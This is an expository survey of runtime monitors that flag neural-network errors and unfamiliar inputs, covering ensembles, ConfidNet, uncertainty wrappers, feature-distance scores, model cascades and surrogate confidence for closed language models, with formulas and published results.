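Members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes. If the five networks in the ImageNet results erred independently, each on 22% of the images, at least three would be wrong on under 8% of them. The ensemble's actual error rate was 19%, so the other networks evidently misclassify most of the images that one gets wrong.

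A standard formula explains why adding members soon stops helping. For numerical predictions, let each member's error have variance *s*² and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{M}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce the variance by 16%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 20%.

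Shared errors harm the monitor more than they harm the average, because members that make the same error agree, and agreement produces high confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then gave it letters. Its uncertainty was generally higher on the letters than on digits, but the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. All of them had learned from the same digits, so retraining them with new random seeds would not teach them about letters. They suggest training the members to make different errors, which might help with mistakes that come from chance but not with those that come from gaps in the data.

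*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) argues that a single larger network can match an ensemble in both accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The ImageNet figures don't test this, because they compare five networks with a single network the size of each member, not with one that uses as much compute as all five. An ensemble does provide a measure of disagreement, which a larger network with a softmax output lacks, and a team can build an ensemble by adding networks to one already in use. The team would need to test on its own task whether the disagreement finds errors that the larger network's own score would miss.

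Storing and running five full copies of a very large model often takes too much memory and compute. To reduce this, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention training a single small network to imitate the ensemble's averaged output, or letting the members share all their weights except those in the final layers. Ensembles of adapters extend the second idea to large pretrained models. Engineers keep the large model fixed and train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter adds one matrix with eight columns and one with eight rows, about 65,000 numbers compared with the original 17 million. Five adapters thus take up little memory, although each still needs its own pass at runtime. However, the members all keep whatever the shared model learned wrongly, and their disagreement reflects only what the adapters learned.

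### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The entropy formula always splits the total uncertainty into two parts, but these parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only if the ensemble members are good models. Suppose every member gives equal probability to 1 and 4 on an image that any person would read as a 4. Mutual information is then zero, so the formula classes all the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning that more data could not remove it. But a few similar training images might remove it, because it comes from a gap in training that all the members share.

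The opposite mistake occurs when members are overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues found test images for which their sampled networks alternated between giving the true class a probability near 1 and near 0. The average of such networks' predictions can still be well calibrated. But if one of those images is ambiguous, the formula will count nearly all of its uncertainty as disagreement, as for image C in the table, and an engineer might waste effort collecting more examples like it.

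Gal and colleagues could check their split on the straight line because they had generated the noise themselves. For photographs, nobody knows how much of the uncertainty is irreducible. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found that none produced a pair of scores that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

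A monitor that only accepts or rejects inputs can avoid the problem by using mean softmax, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. A system that sends ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs to different fallbacks still faces the problem, so its designers would need test images with a known source of difficulty, such as digits on which several human readers disagree and clearly written symbols deliberately left out of the training data.

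## How can a second model be trained to flag the first one's errors?

An ensemble flags errors when its members disagree, so it misses an error when they all make the same mistake. A separately trained monitor can use other evidence, either a record of the monitored network's right and wrong answers or a model of that network's training inputs.

### ConfidNet

Suppose a digit classifier reads a 3 as a 5, giving the 5 a probability of 0.6 and the 3 a probability of 0.3. The softmax score is 0.6, but the probability of the true class, 0.3, would be a better warning. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) show that a prediction must be right if the true class has a probability above one half, because no other class can have more. If there are *K* classes and the true one has less than 1/*K*, some other class must have more, so the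 prediction is wrong. Between these limits the prediction can be right or wrong, but on CIFAR-10 they found very little overlap between the true-class probabilities of correct and incorrect predictions.

Nobody knows the true class at runtime, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate its probability. ConfidNet takes the features that the classifier computes just before its last layer, passes them through five layers of its own and outputs a number $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average squared gap between this number and the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label $y_i^*$:

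$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat c(x_i) - P(y_i^* \mid x_i)\big)^2$$

Corbière and colleagues keep the classifier's weights fixed and, in a second stage, fine-tune a copy of its earlier layers for ConfidNet. This leaves the original predictions unchanged but roughly doubles the computation per image.

They also tried the more obvious target, a right-or-wrong label, but it worked less well on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that a probability carries more information about each example than a binary label, which matters when there are few errors.

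The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, in percent. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last two columns differ in whether ConfidNet learned from the classifier's own training images or from a held-out tenth of the data.

| Data and network | Softmax score | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
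|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| SVHN | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| CamVid | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

When trained on the training images, ConfidNet beat the softmax score every time, though by only a few points outside MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for example, AUROC rose from 91.5% to 92.1%. Enlarging the monitor does not seem to help, since *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) found that adding layers to ConfidNet made no difference.

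### Too few errors to learn from

A network that fits its training set makes few errors on it, which leaves few examples of errors to train a monitor on. Held-out images provide more errors, but the table shows that using them often made the monitor's results worse. In three of the six cases, the monitor did worse than the plain softmax score.

The reason is the number of errors. A digit classifier that is 98% accurate on both kinds of image makes 1,080 errors on 54,000 training images but only 120 on 6,000 held-out ones. Held-out data helps if the network does much worse on new images than on those it was trained on. This happened on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 96% on training images and 66% on held-out ones, and it is the only row where the held-out column has the better result. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

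Another remedy is to train on synthetic errors. Corbière and colleagues suggested this as future work, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports in its literature review that training models on synthesized failures has proved effective. The same review describes methods that build error detection into the training of the main network, which only a team that trains that network can use.

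### A monitor that needs only the output

Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*, designed a monitor for users who cannot access a classifier's features. Its only input is the full list of softmax probabilities, and its training target is whether the classifier was right. They first trained 20 small monitor networks on a public data set for a similar task. Then they picked the 1% of the user's images with the most uncertain monitor outputs, had a person label them, and retrained the monitors' last layers on those labels. They estimated the classifier's accuracy on the user's data as the share of its predictions that the monitors classified as correct.

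They tested it on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and then used on other photographs of ten classes, including images manipulated to cause errors.

| Test images | True accuracy | Monitor's estimate | Average softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.1% | 97.6% |
| CINIC-10 | 76.2% | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| STL-10 | 63.0% | 63.4% | 93.2% |
| Manipulated | 37.8% | 38.7% | 78.8% |

For STL-10, 1% of the data is about 80 images. Over 100 trials, labeling 80 random images and counting the errors gave estimates ranging from 53% to 74%, so the monitor made much better use of the same amount of labeling.

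The monitor was no better than the softmax score at picking out individual errors. On STL-10 its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.797, against 0.792 for softmax, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly lower than for softmax. This is expected, because the monitor must give the same score to any two images with the same softmax probabilities. It did rank errors better than softmax on traffic signs, but three of the four traffic-sign tests drew on images that Shao and colleagues had also used to pre-train the monitor, so those gains are hard to interpret. The method is mainly useful for noticing when a classifier's accuracy has dropped well below its average score, for example to 63% when the scores still average 93%.

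Internal features can contain evidence that the confidence score leaves out. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studies VGGT, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. VGGT's confidence is informative overall, and it failed on 64% of the image pairs in the least confident quarter. Within each quarter, though, confidence ranked failures little better than chance. A probe, which is a small predictor trained on the model's features, still ranked them better than chance. Using the probe to choose between VGGT and a rival program helped very little. VGGT alone scored 19.9%, the rival alone scored 50.8%, and choosing with the probe scored 51.1%. Even perfect choices would have scored only 52.1%, because the rival almost never did worse than VGGT. If the fallback is that good and is practical to run every time, the system may as well always use it.

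### Uncertainty wrappers

Rain on a camera lens makes the image harder to read, regardless of which network processes it. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a monitor that takes such conditions as input and treats the network as a black box. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested such a monitor on images of German traffic signs. They added nine defects to the images, including rain, haze, darkness, motion blur and a dirty or steamed-up lens, with strengths based on weather records and street maps.

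The wrapper is a decision tree that sorts images into leaves through a series of tests, such as whether the blur exceeds some level. Training selects the tests so that images in the same leaf have similar chances of being misread. Groß and colleagues then run a separate set of labeled images through the tree, count the first model's errors in each leaf, and attach an upper bound on the leaf's error rate that should hold with 99.9% confidence. Every leaf must contain at least 200 of these images.

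Suppose the network read all 200 images in a leaf correctly. Its true error rate there could still be 3.4%, because a network with that error rate would get 200 images right about once in a thousand attempts (0.966²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001). The standard upper bound on the leaf's error rate, at 99.9% confidence, is therefore 3.4%. This calculation assumes that the images are independent. But the calibration images came from 392 series, each showing one sign as the car approaches it. Groß and colleagues found strong dependence between errors in the same series, so the real confidence is probably below 99.9%.

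Weather and lens conditions explained only a small part of the errors. Groß and colleagues evaluated the wrapper's estimates with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Predicting the overall error rate of 7.9% for every image would score 0.073. The wrapper scored 0.066, about 9% better.

Using several images of the same sign helped much more. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.6%. Groß and colleagues gave the tree four more inputs: how many earlier answers agreed with the vote, how many images there had been, how many different answers had occurred, and the summed certainty of the agreeing answers. The Brier score was then 32% better than it would have been if the wrapper had always given the overall error rate, and for 66% of cases the wrapper could give a bound of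 0.72%. Multiplying the error probabilities of the images gave badly overconfident estimates, because the errors are not independent. Three images with a 10% chance of error each would have a combined chance of 0.1% if they were, but a dirty lens spoils all three.

People can read a decision tree and check whether its questions make sense, which is an advantage in a safety review. However, its uncertainty estimates can jump abruptly when an input changes slightly. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, give the example of a pedestrian for whom the estimate changes sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 meters from the camera. Of the five softer alternatives they tried, random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising by Brier score, but they are slower and harder to read than a single tree.

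A wrapper that uses only conditions also gives every image in a leaf the same score, however unusual the image. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the conditions with the neural network's own uncertainty. The method starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and why, and links the causes in a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities. At runtime, the system enters the current conditions and obtains an expected performance and its variance. The paper demonstrates the method on object detection for automated parking.

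Both designs depend on engineers listing the right conditions beforehand, and ConfidNet similarly depends on its record of errors. If no training image showed snow, these monitors have not been trained to lower the score for a snow-covered sign. Kläs's group partly addresses this by checking whether the system is being used within its intended scope, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the region the system was designed for. The more general approach is to model the training inputs and reject inputs that do not resemble them.

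### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it on the monitored network's training images, without labels, to minimize the reconstruction error

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image. The code has room only for patterns that were common in training, so an autoencoder trained on sunny highways should rebuild a foggy street badly. The monitor raises the alarm when the error is large. SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars in simulation, works this way.

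In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) use a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a distribution instead of a single code. They want the alarm to switch the car to a "safe track", a control program without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional methods. Their test cases treat sunny highway driving as normal and fog or city streets as outliers.

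An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be small even when the input is unfamiliar. If the code is long enough, the autoencoder can learn to copy almost any image, including ones unlike its training data. A shorter code doesn't fully solve this, because some unfamiliar images are simple. A blank gray wall has less detail than any road scene and may be easier to reconstruct. The error also counts all pixels equally, so a distant pedestrian contributes little to it, while rustling leaves may contribute a lot.

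### Distances between features

The monitored network's own features are often a better place to compare images, since training has shaped them to represent what matters for the task. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these means. If *f*(*x*) is the feature vector of a new input, its score is

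$$M(x) = \max_c\, -\big(f(x) - \mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x) - \mu_c\big).$$

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean relative to the usual variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by 2 in only the second feature, the squared distance is 16.

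For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax score separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 89.9%, compared with 93.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Combining the Mahalanobis scores from all layers and shifting each input slightly in the direction that increases its score raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 99.1%. Shifting the inputs requires extra computation at runtime.

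*Surprise adequacy* is a related idea from software testing. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced it to help engineers choose informative test inputs, and *MetaSel* (2025), a newer method for choosing tests, still includes it among its comparisons. It starts from the activation trace *a*(*x*), the list of activations that an input produces in a chosen layer. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. The distance-based version is a ratio:

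$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(t_1)\|}{\min_{t_2}\|a(t_1) - a(t_2)\|}$$

Here $t_1$ is the nearest training input that the network assigns to the same class as *x*, and $t_2$ runs over the training inputs it assigns to other classes. If $t_1$ is 4 units from the nearest $t_2$, the surprise is 0.5 when *x* is 2 units from $t_1$ and 1.5 when *x* is 6 units from $t_1$.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, retrained the same digit classifier 100 times. The distance-based score separated realistically corrupted digits from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the likelihood-based score. For digits manipulated to fool the network, the likelihood-based AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 depending only on the random start of training. The choice of layer matters even more, and they cite a case in which switching to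 a different layer of the same network lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82. Comparing each input with every training example is slow, but using only a third of the examples reduced the distance-based score's AUROC on manipulated digits by less than 1%. These figures don't measure how many errors a monitor would catch, because Weiss and colleagues counted a corrupted digit as an outlier even if the classifier read it correctly.

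### Feature density and feature collapse

Distances between features are useless if the network gives an unfamiliar picture the same features as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse, and nothing in ordinary training prevents it, since a classifier only needs features that separate its own classes. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, counter it by limiting how far the network can shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs,

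$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2).$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Residual connections and spectral normalization encourage both. With residual connections, each block of layers adds to its input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalization caps how much a layer's weights can stretch a vector. After training, the method fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. An input with a low density under all of these distributions is considered unfamiliar.

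For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the density separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUROC of 97.9%. An ensemble of five networks reached 97.7%, and the entropy of a single network's softmax output reached 94.4%. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, the ensemble did slightly better than the density, with 92.1% against 91.3%. Computing the density takes one pass through one network, but that network must have been trained with the normalization, so a team can't add the full method to a network that has already been trained without it.

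Mukhoti and colleagues also show that density can miss ambiguous inputs. When they added ambiguous digits to MNIST, the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. This makes sense, because a scrawl between 1 and 4 is not unusual among handwritten digits. Softmax entropy separated the two groups, but it could take any value on pictures of clothing. They therefore use density to detect unfamiliar inputs and entropy to detect ambiguous ones. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, offers this combination.

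### Boxes around activations

In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) combine a record of errors with a model of ordinary inputs. For each class, they collect two sets of activations, one from training images that the network correctly assigned to the class and one from those it wrongly assigned to it. They group similar activations within each set and draw a box around each group, storing only the smallest and largest value of each unit. At runtime, the monitor accepts an input if its activations lie only in a box of correct examples, returns "uncertain" if they also lie in a box of wrong ones, and rejects all other inputs.

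In their two-unit example, the correct examples of class 1 form two boxes. In the lower box, the first unit's activation is between 0.078 and 0.222 and the second's is between 0.062 and 0.162. In the upper box, the ranges are 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71. The network assigns both of the following inputs to class 1. The monitor accepts the one with activations of 0.14 and 0.13 because it falls in the lower box, and rejects the one with 0.58 and 0.56 because it falls between the boxes. Without the grouping, a single large box would have covered both inputs and the known errors.

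Wu and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as unknown inputs. The verdict "uncertain" was rare, and in most cases smaller boxes removed it. They take this as a sign that the network separates right from wrong answers well. The verdict may also have been rare because the network made few errors. It was right on 99.76% of the 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 errors, or 14 per class, for drawing the boxes of wrong examples.

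### Combining unfamiliarity with confidence

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* reports that feature methods designed to find outliers are consistently worse than the softmax score at predicting errors. An earlier result suggests why. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that the Mahalanobis score detected outliers just as well when it ignored the classes, and concluded that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Such a score can therefore miss errors on ordinary-looking images.

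The softmax score has the opposite gap. The image classifier in the *Canary* experiments represents each picture with 768 features, and the score reduces them to one number. Small changes to the features affect that number along only one direction, so changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost the same, even if they make the picture unlike anything in the training data.

The proposed monitor, CANARY, combines the two kinds of evidence. It removes the main directions in which the features vary and keeps the remainder, which is what a simple linear autoencoder would fail to rebuild. It then measures how far this remainder is from its nearest neighbors in a class and converts the distance to a percentile. Finally, it mixes the percentile with the softmax score, using a single weight that engineers tune on labeled validation images. Setting one weight takes far fewer examples of errors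 than training a network such as ConfidNet.

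## How can a cheaper or more open model stand in for the monitored one?

Many companies rely on a neural network that is too large to run on their own devices and that they cannot inspect. Each call costs money, and the vendor may return an answer without any probabilities. A second model that does the same task can help with both problems. If it is small enough to run locally, it can answer the inputs it is confident about and pass the rest to the large model. If it is open, its probabilities can serve as a confidence score for the closed model's answers. In their simplest forms, neither use requires the record of errors that ConfidNet and other error predictors are trained on.

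### A small model that answers first

Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, put one monitor on a small local model and another on a large remote one. Their system, BiSupervised, handles each input as follows:

1. It may shrink the input, for example by lowering an image's resolution, so that the local model can be smaller.
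2. The local model makes a prediction, and the local monitor computes its confidence score.
3. If the score is above the local threshold $t_l$, the system uses the local prediction and stops.
4. Otherwise, it sends the original input to the remote model, and the remote monitor scores the new prediction.
5. If this score is above the remote threshold $t_r$, the system uses the remote prediction. If not, it uses the fallback.

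Weiss and Tonella give the example of a wildlife camera. When no animal is in view, the local model classifies the picture correctly with high confidence, so the camera doesn't call the remote model. In fog, the local model might return "beaver" with low confidence, so the camera sends the picture to the remote model, which recognizes a deer. If mud covers the lens, both models have low confidence and the park administration receives a warning. The local model's confidence threshold controls how often the camera calls the remote model, and the remote model's threshold controls how often people have to step in.

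In 2022, a pilot study called CheapET-3 tried the idea on film reviews, without a remote monitor. The full study covered four tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of inputs that had to go to the remote model, with the remote monitor switched off, for the pair to be as accurate as the remote model alone.

| Task | Local model (parameters) | Remote model (parameters) | Local accuracy | Remote accuracy | Remote calls needed |
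|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | custom (79,000) | GPT-3 curie (about 13 billion) | 79.4% | 89.5% | 55% |
| Software issues on GitHub, three types | custom (223,000) | CatIss (125 million) | 71.1% | 82.3% | about 60% |
| ImageNet photographs | MobileNetV3 (2.9 million) | EfficientNetV2L (119 million) | 67.8% | 85.2% | about 60% |
| Answerable questions from SQuADv2, about Wikipedia paragraphs | BERT-Tiny (6 million) | GPT-3 davinci (175 billion) | about 63% | 69.5% | 38% |

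The local model for film reviews read only the first 100 words of each review and had a vocabulary of 2,000 words, but it could still handle more than 45% of the reviews without lowering the overall accuracy. Weiss and Tonella took these shares from the test results. A team that must set its threshold beforehand would probably save a little less, though the curves were smooth enough that a small error in the threshold would not matter much.

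The local monitor used the softmax score for the three classification tasks. An answer to a SQuADv2 question usually has several tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own probability. Multiplying these probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores. For example, five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.59. Weiss and Tonella therefore used the lowest token probability, which would be 0.9 in this example.

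The pair can also be faster than the remote model alone. If the local step takes $t_l^*$ seconds, a remote call takes $t_r^*$ seconds and a share *r* of inputs needs one, the average time is $t_l^* + r\,t_r^*$. On film reviews, the local step took 0.05 seconds and a remote call 0.32. With 55% of reviews needing a remote call, the average was 0.23 seconds. The pair would be slower than the remote model only if more than about 86% needed one.

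### Errors that the remote monitor never receives

With both monitors on, BiSupervised usually did better than the local model with its own monitor. When Weiss and Tonella allowed false alarms on 5% of correctly classified film reviews, BiSupervised accepted 92% of the reviews and was right on 92% of those. The monitored local model accepted 93% and was right on 82%. The comparison favors BiSupervised because only it had access to GPT-3. Comparing it with a monitored GPT-3 would have been a harder test.

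The exception was SQuADv2 with its unanswerable questions included. For 63% of all questions, neither model gave a correct answer. With false alarms at 10%, the pair accepted 81% of the questions and was right on 34% of those, while the local model alone accepted 65% and was right on 39%. Weiss and Tonella think this happened because they had tightened only the remote threshold. A wrong answer that passes the local monitor never reaches the remote one, so a stricter remote monitor cannot catch it.

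### Why the pair can beat the large model

On SQuADv2's answerable questions, the pair reached 72.2% accuracy with 59% remote calls, while GPT-3 alone reached 69.5%. A short calculation explains how adding a weaker model can help. The two systems differ only on the inputs that the local monitor accepts. If these make up a share *c* of all inputs, then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pair}} - \text{acc}_{\text{remote}} = c\,\big(\text{acc}_{\text{local}} - \text{acc}_{\text{remote}}\big)_{\text{on accepted inputs}}.$$

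The pair is more accurate than the large model alone whenever the small model is more accurate than the large one on the inputs it answers itself, even if it is less accurate overall. Here BERT-Tiny answered 41% of the questions and accuracy rose by 2.7 points, so it must have been about 6.6 points more accurate than GPT-3 on those questions.

Weiss and Tonella attribute the gain to the two models' complementary abilities. The scoring may also have contributed, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. BERT-Tiny, the small model, had been trained on this data set, so part of its advantage may have been that its answers fit the expected format. GPT-3 was given only one example in its prompt. In early trials it often replied in full sentences, which would have counted as wrong, until Weiss and Tonella asked for answers that were as short as possible.

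The gain was slight on film reviews and negligible on the other two tasks. Weiss and Tonella treat such gains as a welcome side effect rather than a design goal, because so few models fit on a small device that it may be infeasible to search for one that complements the remote model.

### When low confidence is the wrong reason to call the large model

A remote call is worth its cost only if it is likely to improve the answer. The small model's confidence says nothing about whether the large model will do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best rule for a cascade, a sequence of models in which each can pass an input on to the next. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the true probabilities that the small and the large model are right on input *x*, and let *c* be the cost of a call, measured in errors. The system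 should call the large model when

$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c.$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback is always right ($p_2 = 1$). More generally, a threshold on $p_1$ alone is as good as the best rule if $p_1$ ranks the inputs in the same order as $p_1 - p_2$. This holds when the large model is equally reliable on every input.

It can fail badly when the large model is a specialist. Suppose the large model was trained mainly on dogs:

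| Photograph | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Vase | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.10 |

A confidence threshold sends the vase to the second network first, although that network is less likely to classify it correctly. Jitkrittum and colleagues reproduced this problem on ImageNet by training the second network on all the dog images but only 2% or 4% of the other images. Comparing the two networks' softmax scores then worked clearly better than using the small network's score alone. The comparison added little when the second network had been trained on all the images.

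Noisy labels cause a related problem. In another experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of some CIFAR-100 classes. Both networks could then only guess on those classes, so calls to the larger one were wasted. Calls are also wasted on ambiguous inputs such as the scrawl between 1 and 4. Weiss and Tonella suggest sending an input to the remote model only if the local model's uncertainty is epistemic, but the attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty have shown that this is hard to determine.

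Confidence also did worse under a distribution shift. Both networks were trained on data in which some classes had 500 images and others only 50, and Jitkrittum and colleagues tested them on equal numbers from each class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so sending it inputs from those classes helped most.

Comparing the two scores directly would mean running the large model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a tiny network to estimate the gain from using the large model, given the small model's output probabilities. They trained it on held-out examples, with a target of 1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. The learned rules beat plain confidence in all three difficult settings and hardly differed from it in the ordinary ones. But they can overfit. When the specialist's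 training set included 8% of the non-dog images, the learned rule did well on its own training data but failed to generalize, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

Researchers have also built cascades of language models. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) runs the large model once on part of the task data, records how uncertain its outputs are, and trains a small helper model to predict that uncertainty from the input text alone. The cascade can then use both models' uncertainty to decide whether to call the large model, without running it first. *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023) makes this decision at every token. A small model generates the text, and whenever its highest token probability falls below a threshold, the large model supplies the next token.

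A cascade also needs a small model whose confidence is informative, and similar models can differ a lot in this. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for educational scoring in which the small model outputs its confidence as a number. Claude Haiku's confidence values separated right from wrong scores with an AUROC of 0.857. Gemini Lite's reached only 0.678 because it gave just three values and hardly varied between them, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

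For an agent that carries out long tasks, it takes less compute to choose between a small and a larger model before the work starts. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of solving a computer task from its description alone. On one benchmark, the larger model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. A threshold that took these estimates at face value would therefore leave too many tasks with the small models, so engineers would have to set it from observed results.

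### Borrowing an open model's confidence

In November 2023, the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude did not give users the models' answer probabilities. Users could ask the models to state their confidence in words or numbers, but the replies were not very informative. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried taking the confidence from an open model instead, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it the same multiple-choice questions as GPT-4 and used the probability of its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer.

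They tested this on up to 250 questions from each of 12 sets, eight of them subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They mainly measured the area under the accuracy-acceptance curve, which is the accuracy on accepted questions averaged over all acceptance rates. Random scores would give an area equal to GPT-4's overall accuracy, 73.5%. GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, Llama 2's probabilities gave 82.1%, and a weighted mixture of the two gave 83.4%. Llama 2's probabilities beat the stated confidence on nine of the 12 sets.

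AUROC gives a less favorable picture of the surrogate alone:

| Monitored model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2 probabilities | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.515 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.644 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.650 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The surrogate was much better than GPT-3.5's stated confidence, which was almost worthless. For GPT-4, the surrogate barely changed the AUROC but raised the area by 1.6 points, probably because the area gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking. The mixture improved both measures, so most of the evidence for GPT-4 favors using Llama 2 to supplement the stated confidence.

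The mixture helps because GPT-4's stated confidence has so many ties. It was exactly 0.9 for half of all questions and took only eight different values overall, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456. With a weight α on the surrogate, the mixed score is

$$c = (1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\,c_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

Suppose GPT-4 states a confidence of 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities on the same questions are 0.95 and 0.40. With a weight of α = 0.001 on Llama 2's probabilities, the mixed scores are 0.90005 and 0.8995, which breaks the tie. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 still scores below both. This weight produced 86% of the best weight's improvement in area.

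Llama 2's confidence helps predict whether GPT-4 is right because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.39 between the questions that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered correctly, and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B. Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 means that GPT-4 is right on roughly 88% of the questions that the 70B model gets right and 53% of those it gets wrong. For the 13B model, the figures are about 82% and 66%, so its failures are weaker evidence that GPT-4 is wrong. Although the 13B model answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly, its probabilities still gave an area under the curve comparable to or better than that of GPT-4's stated confidence.

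### Scoring the answer itself

Llama 2's score in this scheme does not depend on GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 chooses B and Llama 2 gives C a probability of 0.9, the system accepts B with a confidence of 0.9, although Llama 2's output is evidence against B.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the monitored model's answer through a second model, the verifier, and read off how probable the verifier makes each token. Their score is the verifier's perplexity on an answer of *T* tokens:

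$$\text{CMP} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\big)\Big)$$

If three tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If one of them has a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to 5.0. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives the token "1942" a low probability. The verifier only reads the answer, in a single pass, which takes much less computation than writing one.

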